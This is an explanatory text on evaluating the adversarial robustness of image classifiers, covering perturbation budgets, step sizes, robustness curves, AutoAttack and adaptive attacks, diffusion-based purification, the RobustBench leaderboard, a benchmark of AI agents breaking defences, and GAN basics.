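For a linear classifier, a formula gives the effect of $\epsilon$ exactly. Let the lead of the correct class over a rival be $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$. A change $\delta$ adds $w \cdot \delta$ to the lead, so the attacker wants the permitted $\delta$ that makes this product as negative as possible. The best choice depends on the norm:

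- In $l_\infty$, every value may move by $\epsilon$. The attacker moves each one against the sign of its weight, and the lead falls by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.
- In $l_2$, the attacker moves straight against $w$. The lead falls by $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of $w$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no other direction does better.
- In $l_1$, a unit of change has the most effect on the value with the largest weight. The attacker spends the whole budget there, and the lead falls by $\epsilon \max_i |w_i|$.

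One rule covers all three:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \leq \epsilon} w \cdot \delta = -\epsilon \, \lVert w \rVert_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Here $\lVert w \rVert_q$ is the dual norm of the weights. The lead shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$ and reaches zero at $\epsilon = m(x) / \lVert w \rVert_q$, which is the distance that FAB estimates at each step. The formula ignores the limits on pixel values, which can only make the attack harder.

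FAB's first estimate for the three-pixel classifier with its original constant was 0.05 in $l_\infty$. With the same slopes of −3, +2 and −1, the boundary is 0.30/3.74 = 0.08 away in $l_2$ and 0.30/3 = 0.10 away in $l_1$.

The true $l_\infty$ distance is 0.06 because the slopes change on the way. A neural network's slopes also change from place to place, so the lead may fall faster or more slowly than the gradient at the original image implies. Gradient masking is an extreme case. Where the gradient is close to zero, the formula predicts that almost no change will be large enough, even if an adversarial example lies nearby. The pixel range also matters at large budgets, since a value that has reached 0 or 1 can't go any further.

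### Customary budgets

Most published scores use one of a few budgets:

| Dataset | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$ | $l_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | – | – |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3 | 40 |

It is clearer how the standard values of epsilon spread than why researchers first chose them. In 2017, Mądry's team tested at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and later defences could be compared with theirs only at the same budgets. In 2020, Croce and Hein attacked most defences at the budgets each defence's designers had used, and RobustBench then fixed a single budget for each of its leaderboards. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of one budget arbitrary. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to justify any limit they set, because a small budget is meant to ensure that changes within it don't alter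 what the image shows.

The budgets in one row of the table are not equivalent. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an $l_2$ norm of 1.74 and an $l_1$ norm of about 96, which exceeds the $l_2$ budget of 0.5 and the $l_1$ budget of 12. An $l_2$ budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only 2.3/255. A classifier that withstands every $l_2$ change of up to 0.5 therefore also withstands every $l_\infty$ change of up to 2.3/255, but it may not withstand changes of 8/255. Robustness to $l_\infty$ changes of 8/255 guarantees robustness to $l_2$ changes only up to 0.031.

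The classifier determines which of the three budgets does the most damage. On the earlier linear classifier, with 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, the $l_\infty$ budget lowers the lead by 0.96, the $l_2$ budget by 0.28 and the $l_1$ budget by 0.12. If one weight is 1 and the others are zero, the order reverses. The $l_\infty$ attacker can lower the lead by only 0.03 and the $l_2$ attacker by 0.5, while the $l_1$ attacker can move that pixel to the end of its range.

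### Step sizes and the number of steps

If an evaluator raises $\epsilon$ but keeps the other settings, the attack may not test the larger budget. The steps may be too few or too small for a pixel to cross its permitted range, which is $2\epsilon$ wide, as in the MNIST tests by Mądry's team. With $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, a pixel can cross the full range only if $T\alpha \geq 2\epsilon$.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, give an example in which PGD was weaker than FGSM because its steps were too small for the budget. They trained small neural networks to detect phishing links and network intrusions from tables of numbers, and attacked them at budgets of up to 0.30 standard deviations per feature. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10 from its starting point, while FGSM used the full budget in one step. On the phishing data,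 accuracy averaged over all the budgets was 61.0% under FGSM and 72.5% under PGD. PGD became stronger when they increased its step size, which confirmed that the small steps had weakened it.

Even when the steps' combined length is at least $\epsilon$, an attack may not reach the edge of its budget, because steps in different directions partly cancel. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) found that some standard step sizes left the attack well inside its budget. To correct this, the paper treats the search as a random walk, in which $T$ steps of length $\alpha$ typically end about $\alpha\sqrt{T}$ from the start. To reach $\epsilon$ in $l_2$, the step size should then be about $\epsilon/\sqrt{T}$. For 100 steps that is $\epsilon/10$, ten times what a straight path would need.

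Evaluators usually avoid the problem by setting the step size to a fixed fraction of the budget. Durgule used $\epsilon/4$ for every attack whose path the study recorded. After comparing step sizes at large budgets for their FAB experiments, Croce and Hein chose $\epsilon/2$ in $l_1$, compared with $\epsilon/10$ in $l_\infty$.

Larger budgets tend to need more steps as well as longer ones, because a gradient describes the loss surface accurately only over a short distance, and that distance doesn't grow with $\epsilon$. A step of $\epsilon/4$ is 2/255 at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, but 8/255 at a budget of 32/255. A search that has converged at one $\epsilon$ may therefore not have converged at a larger one.

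### Budgets that no classifier can withstand

At a large enough budget, no classifier can do better than chance, so an attack that leaves accuracy above chance there is faulty. With an $l_\infty$ budget of 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every MNIST digit into the same uniform grey square. The classifier must give all of these squares the same label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 10% if the ten digits are equally common. The same argument applies to CIFAR-10, and to $l_2$ budgets of 14 on MNIST and 27.7 on CIFAR-10.

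Smaller budgets can also make perfect robustness impossible. If two images of different classes are no more than $2\epsilon$ apart, the image halfway between them is within $\epsilon$ of both. Any label the classifier gives this midpoint will differ from the correct label of at least one of the two images, so an attack starting from that image can succeed.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) illustrates why the large-budget check on Carlini and colleagues' list is useful. A model trained for a budget of 0.5 kept about 80% accuracy under the PGD attack used in its training. If this budget is an $l_\infty$ bound on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, then by the grey-image argument the model's true robust accuracy cannot be that high on any task with ten equally common classes.

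Other checks had not revealed the problem. PGD was stronger than FGSM, accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, and neither ten restarts nor 2,000 steps made much difference. Passing the check is much less informative than failing it, because 0.5 is sixteen times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and an attack that works at 0.5 can still miss many errors at the smaller budget.

### Minimum-norm attacks and robustness curves

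A score at one budget can mislead about which model is more robust. IGEBM, another network that models images as well as classifying them, correctly classifies only 45.06% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, about half as many as JEM. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), the paper that introduced JEM, nevertheless found IGEBM more robust than JEM at $l_\infty$ budgets above 12/255, and more robust than an adversarially trained network above 18/255. A weak attack can also misplace the budget at which one model overtakes another. The 2021 tests with 20-step PGD suggest that IGEBM is already ahead of JEM at 8/255, where it scored 32.19% against JEM's 6.11%.

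*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which tested 16 defended models with 15 attacks, therefore recommends plotting accuracy against the budget. Each run of an attack like PGD gives one point on this curve. To find the rest, the paper tries a series of budgets on each image and then uses binary search to narrow down the smallest one that succeeds. This takes many runs, and binary search assumes that an attack that fails at one budget would also fail at every smaller one. FGSM on the altered three-pixel classifier fails at 0.10 but succeeds at 0.05, so a search that began at 0.10 would try only larger budgets and miss the success at 0.05.

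Minimum-norm attacks such as FAB avoid the repeated runs. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest harmful change found for image $x$, the robust accuracy at any budget is

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \big[\, d(x) > \epsilon \,\big]$$

Suppose an attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier mislabel each of five images, and finds sizes of 0, 3, 6, 10 and 20, in units of 1/255. The first size is 0 because the classifier mislabels that image without any perturbation. Ordinary accuracy is then 80%, and robust accuracy is 60% at an epsilon of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255.

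The attack may have missed smaller changes, so every point on the curve is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. This curve can't rise even if the attack is weak, so the evaluator can't use a rise as a warning sign. The evaluator can instead check whether the curve reaches zero, because it levels off above zero when the attack found no adversarial example for some images.

Some papers summarize the curve of accuracy against epsilon by the median distance, which is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. This number can depend heavily on the attack. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports that two older attacks in $l_0$ and $l_1$ often failed on defended models, while its own attack succeeded on nearly every image and found changes up to one or two orders of magnitude smaller. Distance is still a better measure than success rate for attacks with no limit on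 the size of the change, as Carlini and colleagues note.

The area under the curve is another common summary. It equals the average distance, because each image adds a strip of height $1/n$ and width $d(x)$. For a given model, a smaller area means a stronger attack. Cinà and colleagues warn against comparing these areas between models with different ordinary accuracy, because the curves start at different heights.

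### Thirty models compared at every budget

Scionis and colleagues tested whether such curves could replace AutoAttack's single score. They attacked 30 published robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, using 1,000 images per model in $l_0$, $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, which they also ran with random restarts and against specific wrong classes. The one new attack among the seven adapts APGD by estimating the distance to the boundary with the dual-norm formula, then reducing the budget after each success and increasing it after each failure.

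For each image, they kept the smallest change that any attack had found. The sizes of these changes give the lowest curve the pool can produce, which they call the attack frontier. Running the whole pool takes too much computation for everyday use, so they looked for smaller ensembles that came close to the frontier with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries (forward or backward passes) per image. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the addition that improves the curve most per extra query. They used 17 of the models to choose the ensembles and the other 13 to test them.

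The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on those 13 models. AutoAttack has no standard $l_0$ version to compare with.

| Norm | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the customary budget | Average robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| $l_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
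| $l_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensemble is substantially stronger than AutoAttack in $l_2$. On one ImageNet model with a budget of 3, the ensemble reduced accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. In $l_\infty$, which evaluators use most, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the standard budget.

The whole-curve results in $l_\infty$ are nearly tied, and the comparison method may slightly favour the ensembles. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

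AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries on the test models in $l_\infty$, because it stops attacking an image once it succeeds. This is fewer than 12,000 queries, but it gives only one point of the curve.

The ranking of the models changed with the budget. Across ten budgets in $l_2$, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. In $l_\infty$, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. With only 1,000 images per model, some swaps between nearly equal models are probably noise, but noise is a less likely explanation for a move of five places.

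Most changes in the $l_\infty$ ranking seem to happen below the usual budget. The study found only one pair of models whose $l_\infty$ curves crossed above it. At 4/255 on ImageNet, one model had 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and the other had 45.2%, but the second was more accurate at larger budgets. For these models, the ranking at the usual budget predicts the ranking at larger budgets fairly well, but is less reliable for smaller budgets, where ordinary accuracy matters more.

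The study introduces the Defense Optimality Index to rank models without choosing a budget. For each image, the index uses the largest distance achieved by any model in the comparison. These distances describe an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. A model's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve, which equals the ratio of the two models' average distances.

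Suppose model A has distances of 1, 4 and 7 on three images, and model B has a distance of 3 on each. The best distances for the three images are 3, 4 and 7, which add up to 14. A's index is therefore 12/14, or 86%, and B's is 9/14, or 64%. Yet at a budget of 2, B classifies all three images correctly and A only two. The index avoids picking one budget by weighting all budgets equally, but equal weighting is also a choice, and it favors A in this example.

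This weighting changed the order at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking in $l_\infty$. A model by Gowal and others came first with an index of 87.7%, ahead of two models at about 84%, although both had scored higher at 8/255 (67.8% against 66.5%). It ranked only 16th of 20 in $l_2$ and 14th in $l_1$. A model trained for $l_1$ robustness ranked first in $l_1$, third in $l_2$ and 16th in $l_\infty$. On ImageNet, three models ranked near the top in all four norms, so a model does not have to specialise in this way.

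Curves can also save computation. Extra queries can only lower a curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model without finishing the attack.

The index depends on which models and attacks are compared, and adding a better model would lower the other models' scores. A more serious limitation for testing new defences is that every attack in the pool uses gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the results are unreliable for defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack for such cases.

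### When the budget is large enough to change the label

A classifier should keep its answer only as long as the image still shows the same thing. The grey square clearly doesn't, but perturbations with much smaller budgets can also change what an image shows.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. They then tested whether people could still recognise the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also labelled the unaltered versions.

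Each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the originals. On average, people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4. If they had also recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would have been 90.46%. In the team's separate projections, robust accuracy levelled off at a similar figure, 90%, however large the network and its training set became.

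The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The other invalid images showed nothing clear. Excluding all the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

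Some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The network's ordinary accuracy was 93.68%, so it had already misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before they were altered. The corrected score of 79.49% is also probably too high, because AutoAttack stops at the first error it finds for each image. When that result is invalid, a different change within 8/255 might still cause an error and leave the object recognisable.

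Three raters from one research team can't settle where the human limit lies, and Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images into an online quiz so others could add to the estimate. They also cite earlier work that found attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. If so, a budget small enough not to fool people when attacking the networks of 2017 may be too large for more robust ones. The Defense Optimality Index is also vulnerable to this problem, because it gives full weight to budgets well above 8/255, where the original label is less likely to be correct.

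## What AutoAttack misses and which attacks are run beside it

AutoAttack's fixed settings suit networks that have usable gradients, always produce the same output for the same image and compute it in a single forward pass. RobustBench accepts only such networks. Many published defences lack at least one of these properties, and AutoAttack can overestimate their robust accuracy by tens of percentage points. Evaluators then have to design an attack tailored to the defence.

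### Three kinds of model that RobustBench excludes

Croce and colleagues argue that the excluded defences mostly make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness.

One exclusion is models whose gradient with respect to the image is zero, such as those that round pixel values first. Their score depends on Square Attack alone. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, that attack left accuracy about nine points higher than the full suite did, so a rounding step that disabled the other three attacks could raise the network's score by about nine points without making it more robust.

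RobustBench also excludes models that use randomness. With these models, attackers have to average gradients over many draws, and the meaning of robust accuracy becomes unclear. Suppose a randomised classifier labels an attacked image correctly 90% of the time. An evaluator who tests the image once will probably count it as robust, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one error.

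The remaining exclusion covers models that run an optimisation loop on each image before classifying it, for example to adjust the image until it looks more typical. An attacker who wants the gradient has to differentiate through every pass of the loop, which takes a great deal of computation or is impossible. Attackers often use an approximation instead, and a poor one makes the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and colleagues say they will relax these rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for such models.

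### The warnings AutoAttack prints

AutoAttack prints a warning if a model seems to break one of these rules, or if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images in a test set of 10,000) after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The second warning automates the black-box check on the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

Croce and colleagues added this warning because Square Attack lowered the robust accuracy of Xiao and others' network by more than ten points. They then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. This network was the only flagged model on the leaderboard at the time.

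The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence, because the 0.2-point test compares AutoAttack's components with one another and can't detect a defence that defeats all of them.

### How an adaptive attack is built

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. They compare it to the final test of a model on unseen data. If the designers change the defence afterwards, they need a new adaptive attack.

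By 2020, almost every new defence came with a test its designers called adaptive, up from about a third in 2018. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Florian Tramèr and three colleagues, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Many designers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own. Tramèr's team needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own.

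One of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All, the defence by Xiao and others in which each layer keeps only its largest values. For the version that kept a tenth of the values, the designers claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with adversarial training and 13.1% without it. Tramèr's team worked as follows:

1. They looked for gaps in the original evaluation. The designers had run gradient-based attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Their one black-box test used adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy, which often transfer poorly. They had not tried any black-box attack that queries the defended network itself.
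2. They ran PGD for 400 steps and watched the loss. It fluctuated widely, and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance.
3. They plotted the lead of the correct class along a random direction from an image. It stayed almost constant for a tiny distance, jumped to a new value and stayed constant again.
4. They replaced the gradient at a single point with an estimate of the average slope over a wider area. Each estimate used 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, and the attack took 100 steps.

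Averaging helps even where the slope is zero. Every step of a staircase is flat, for example, but comparing the average height ahead with the average height behind shows which way the stairs go up.

The attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% with adversarial training and 0% without it. Ordinary adversarial training would have worked far better than this combination, since Mądry's network keeps 44% accuracy under AutoAttack. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training had been too weak.

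Another of the thirteen defences needed a completely different attack. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits shift in an unusual way. Its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. It catches PGD easily because PGD makes the model unusually confident in the wrong answer. It also catches minimum-norm attacks easily, because their images lie so close to the decision boundary that noise often changes the answer.

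Tramèr's team instead picked an ordinary image from another class and searched for a change to the input that would reproduce that image's logits. The detector caught 17% of these attacks, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When the team also averaged their objective over the noise, the detector caught none. AutoAttack would probably not have revealed this weakness however long it ran, because none of its components is designed to make the logits look ordinary.

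The paper concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

### Diffusion-based purification

A purification defence cleans each image before passing it to a classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first mixes the attacked image $x_a$ with random noise $z$:

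$$x' = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\, z$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, for example, the image keeps 95% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, several times larger than a change of 8/255. The noise must be strong enough to drown out the attacker's change without also erasing the object.

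Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure, a purification defence, by running AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy. The best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data had 65.24%, so purification appeared to be the better defence.

That result depended on the gradient. Standard software computes a gradient by storing every intermediate result, which takes too much memory when an image passes through a large network dozens of times. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and is accurate only if numerical errors stay small.

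Calculating the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing takes less computation, but this shortcut, which Athalye's team had used against older defences, works poorly against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that these purifiers noticeably alter even clean images, so the shortcut gives a misleading gradient.

Later evaluators computed the full gradient by storing only some of the intermediate results and recalculating the rest when needed. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this in *ADBM* with 200 steps of PGD and 20 random draws per step, and DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 45.83%. Doubling the number of steps or draws made no real difference.

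*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found mistakes in the earlier code for full gradients as well. Rounding sometimes made the denoising network run at slightly different time points in the forward and backward calculations, and some evaluations averaged over too few random draws. In a test that counted an image as robust only if the classifier got all ten purified copies right, DiffPure's accuracy was 36.91% with the older code and 17.19% with the corrected code.

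The published figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 differ in both the attack and the rule for counting an image as robust:

| Evaluation | Rule | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning step ignored in the gradient | One purified copy | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint method | One purified copy | 70.64% |
| Li and colleagues, full gradient | One purified copy | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradient | One purified copy | 48.05% |
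| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradient | Majority of ten copies | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradient | All ten copies correct | 17.19% |

The 48.05% comes from an attack with only ten steps, so it doesn't contradict the lower figure from Li and colleagues. The evaluations also used different classifiers, and with between 256 and 512 images each, differences of two or three points may be chance.

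The right rule depends on how people use the classifier. If an attacker can keep resubmitting an image, as with a spam filter, the last row is the most relevant. If the defender purifies each image ten times and takes a vote, the row above it applies. A deterministic network has the same score under every rule, and its 65.24% is higher than DiffPure's corrected accuracy under all of them, which reverses the original conclusion.

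*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a separate test of a diffusion-based purifier on 64 images that were classified correctly before the attack. After 100 steps of PGD, the estimated worst-case robustness was 14.1%. The test took two days on two data-centre GPUs, which helps explain why weak evaluations of these defences went unchallenged for so long.

A later purifier, MimicDiffusion, lost even more accuracy. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as a guide. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues found that the original evaluation had missed the gradient through the guidance. Computing that gradient requires second derivatives, which common software doesn't compute by default. With the gradient included, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote over 128 copies, and to 2.73% when every copy had to be correct.

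Researchers disagree about whether testing purification defences requires a special kind of attack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with averaged gradients beat AutoAttack on these defences. In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues objected that averaging over all random draws can mislead the attacker, and built an attack that concentrates on the draws where the defence is most likely to fail.

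Kassis and colleagues reran that attack with their corrected gradients. When predictions were decided by majority vote, it lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 1.17 points more than the standard attack, a difference of three images out of 256. On another purifier, GDMP, it was 8.6 points weaker. Accurate gradients therefore seem to matter more than a specialised method.

Randomness also seems to provide much of the protection that remains. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random draws and concluded that these defences rely mainly on randomness to evade attacks and can remove little of the perturbation. Newer purifiers may do better. *TARO* (2026) presents one that kept substantial accuracy under an attack by Kassis and colleagues that reduced the accuracy of two standard purifiers to 0.0%. That attack makes smooth changes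 across neighbouring pixels and limits how different the image looks, not the size of the change in any norm, so the result isn't comparable with the figures above.

### Stronger general attacks

Other researchers have tried to improve on AutoAttack for ordinary networks without designing a new attack for each network. Their methods also use fixed settings, so they are easy to run beside AutoAttack.

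**Margin decomposition** addresses a problem that Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Imbalanced Gradients*. An attack on the margin is meant to both raise the best wrong logit and lower the correct one. If these goals require opposite changes to a pixel, the one with the steeper slope determines the change, even if that change doesn't help the attack succeed.

In a made-up example, an image has one pixel that can move by 0.10 in either direction, and the correct logit leads the wrong one by 1.0. Raising the pixel by 0.01 lowers the correct logit by 0.3 and the wrong one by 0.2, so the lead falls to 0.9 and the attack raises the pixel. Beyond that point, the correct logit stops falling while the wrong one continues to fall, and the attack gets stuck. Lowering the pixel by the full 0.10 would raise the wrong logit by 2.0 and the correct one by only 0.5, putting the wrong class ahead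 by 0.5, but the gradient of the margin at the starting point leads the attack to raise the pixel instead.

Ma and colleagues therefore split the attack into two stages. The first tries to change only one logit, alternating between the wrong class's and the correct class's with each restart. The second targets the full margin. On six of 17 defended models, this lowered robust accuracy by more than two points compared with the best single attack they tested. They identify label smoothing, a training method that discourages complete confidence in one class, as a major cause of the imbalance.

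The two-point gain is over single attacks, so it does not show how much margin decomposition adds to the full AutoAttack. Ma and colleagues report that an ensemble version beat AutoAttack on most of their models. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) gives the count as 16 of 20 models, but this does not show how large the difference was.

**Constraint relaxation** lets the search leave the permitted set for a while. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, reason that an adversarially trained network has learned to resist searches that stay within $\epsilon$. Their attack runs in cycles of 30 steps. At a budget of 8/255, the first cycle works like this:

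- For the first ten steps, the change may be as large as 12/255.
- The limit then returns to 8/255.
- At step 20 (counting from 0), the attack cuts the change back to 4/255 for a single step, as a partial restart.
- The search continues at 8/255 until the cycle ends.

Each new cycle halves the step size and the extra allowance, so the first ten steps of the next cycle may go up to 10/255. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to 8/255 and checks whether the model misclassifies it. Only these clipped copies count as adversarial examples, so the threat model stays the same.

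The attack beat AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models: 54 of 60 for CIFAR-10, 28 of 30 for CIFAR-100 and 13 of 15 for ImageNet. It needed about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. On one graphics processor, AutoAttack took about 115 hours for one of the top two CIFAR-10 models and about 177 hours for the other.

Pan and colleagues' attack adds little strength to AutoAttack. They examined 18 test images on which their attack fooled one CIFAR-10 model and AutoAttack did not. Counting those errors as well would lower the model's robust accuracy by 0.18 percentage points.

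Other additions give similar results. The designers of the top three CIFAR-10 models of 2021 combined AutoAttack with an attack that tries a different wrong class at each restart. According to Croce and colleagues, the combination was stronger than AutoAttack alone by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06 points. SDM also added less than half a point, while the $l_2$ ensembles from *Adversarial Frontiers* added 1.5 points.

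Gaps this small rarely change a conclusion about an adversarially trained network. The top three models of 2021 were 0.7 and 1.2 points apart, so the stronger attacks left their order unchanged. But if a new defence beats its rival by only 0.2 points, the choice of attack could decide which one looks better. To address this, Pan ran a second attack suite, CR, beside AutoAttack in the 2026 study of catastrophic overfitting. The training methods ranked in the same order under both suites on all three datasets, including one where the new method led by only 0.59 points.

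Attacks that need less computation remain useful even if they add little strength. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) names Minimum-Margin Attack as another method meant to give reliable estimates with much less computation.

### The RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026

*VanillaBench* took its figures from RobustBench and published them in July 2026. Its snapshot covers 186 models in four categories, two of which use the customary $l_\infty$ budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

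| Dataset and budget | Models | Average accuracy, unaltered images | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model, by Amini and others, has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. Its robust accuracy is 1.57 points above that of the model by Bartoldson's team (73.71%) and 8.7 points above that of the leader from March 2021. The snapshot has no CIFAR-10 models from after 2024, so progress has either slowed or moved off this leaderboard. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.94% accuracy on unaltered images, about 13 points below the best standard model.

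*VanillaBench* is inconsistent about the CIFAR-10 results. Its main text gives the highest robust accuracy as 75.28%, which fits the other published results, but the captions of two charts limit robust models to 64%, both in robust accuracy and in accuracy on unaltered images. Both limits must be wrong, because the current leader exceeds them by a wide margin, as did the leader in 2021.

The RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and, in a separate column, the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved, which is sometimes lower. RobustBench describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and invites outside researchers to submit stronger attack results.

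### AI agents that attack defences

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and few defences are tested with one by anyone except their designers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. Each agent receives a defence's code and a description of the defence, usually the paper that introduced it. The agent must write a program that produces adversarial examples within the set limits. The score is the defended model's accuracy on the resulting images, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning.

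To find defences, the team searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted over ten years on a large preprint server. They narrowed these down to 211 clearly relevant and varied papers with public code. They couldn't get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it needed outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The team added 24 defences from a course, which had been rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

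| Agent | Course exercises broken (of 24) | Research defences broken (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Best on exercises (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 75% | 13% |
| Best on research code | 54% | 21% |

The agent that did best on the exercises broke only about seven of the research defences, so much of the difficulty seems to come from working with untidy research code. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which an agent could have seen in training, but giving agents the attack paper did not improve their success rate much. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating a successful attack as conclusive evidence against a defence, because they may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defences.

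These scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026, because they come from models available by early 2025 and coding agents have improved greatly since then. Talluri still cited the 2025 figures in April 2026. Even a 21% success rate weakens the claim by Tramèr's team that adaptive attacks can't be automated. An agent that broke most of the research defences would let evaluators run a tailored attack on every new defence as routinely as they now run AutoAttack.

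## Unrestricted attacks that search inside a GAN

An attacker who makes images from scratch must ensure that people will recognise them as a chosen class. In 2018, Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN) for this. They set the GAN to generate one class, such as the digit 3, and searched among the many 3s it can produce for one that the classifier gets wrong.

### How a GAN learns to make images

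Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs as two neural networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, called a latent vector, into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

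$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ln D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ln\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for a real photograph and 0.2 for a fake, this pair contributes $\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8 = -0.33$. If the generator improves until its fake also gets 0.9, the value drops to $\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1 = -2.41$. Ideally, generated images have the same distribution as real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every image.

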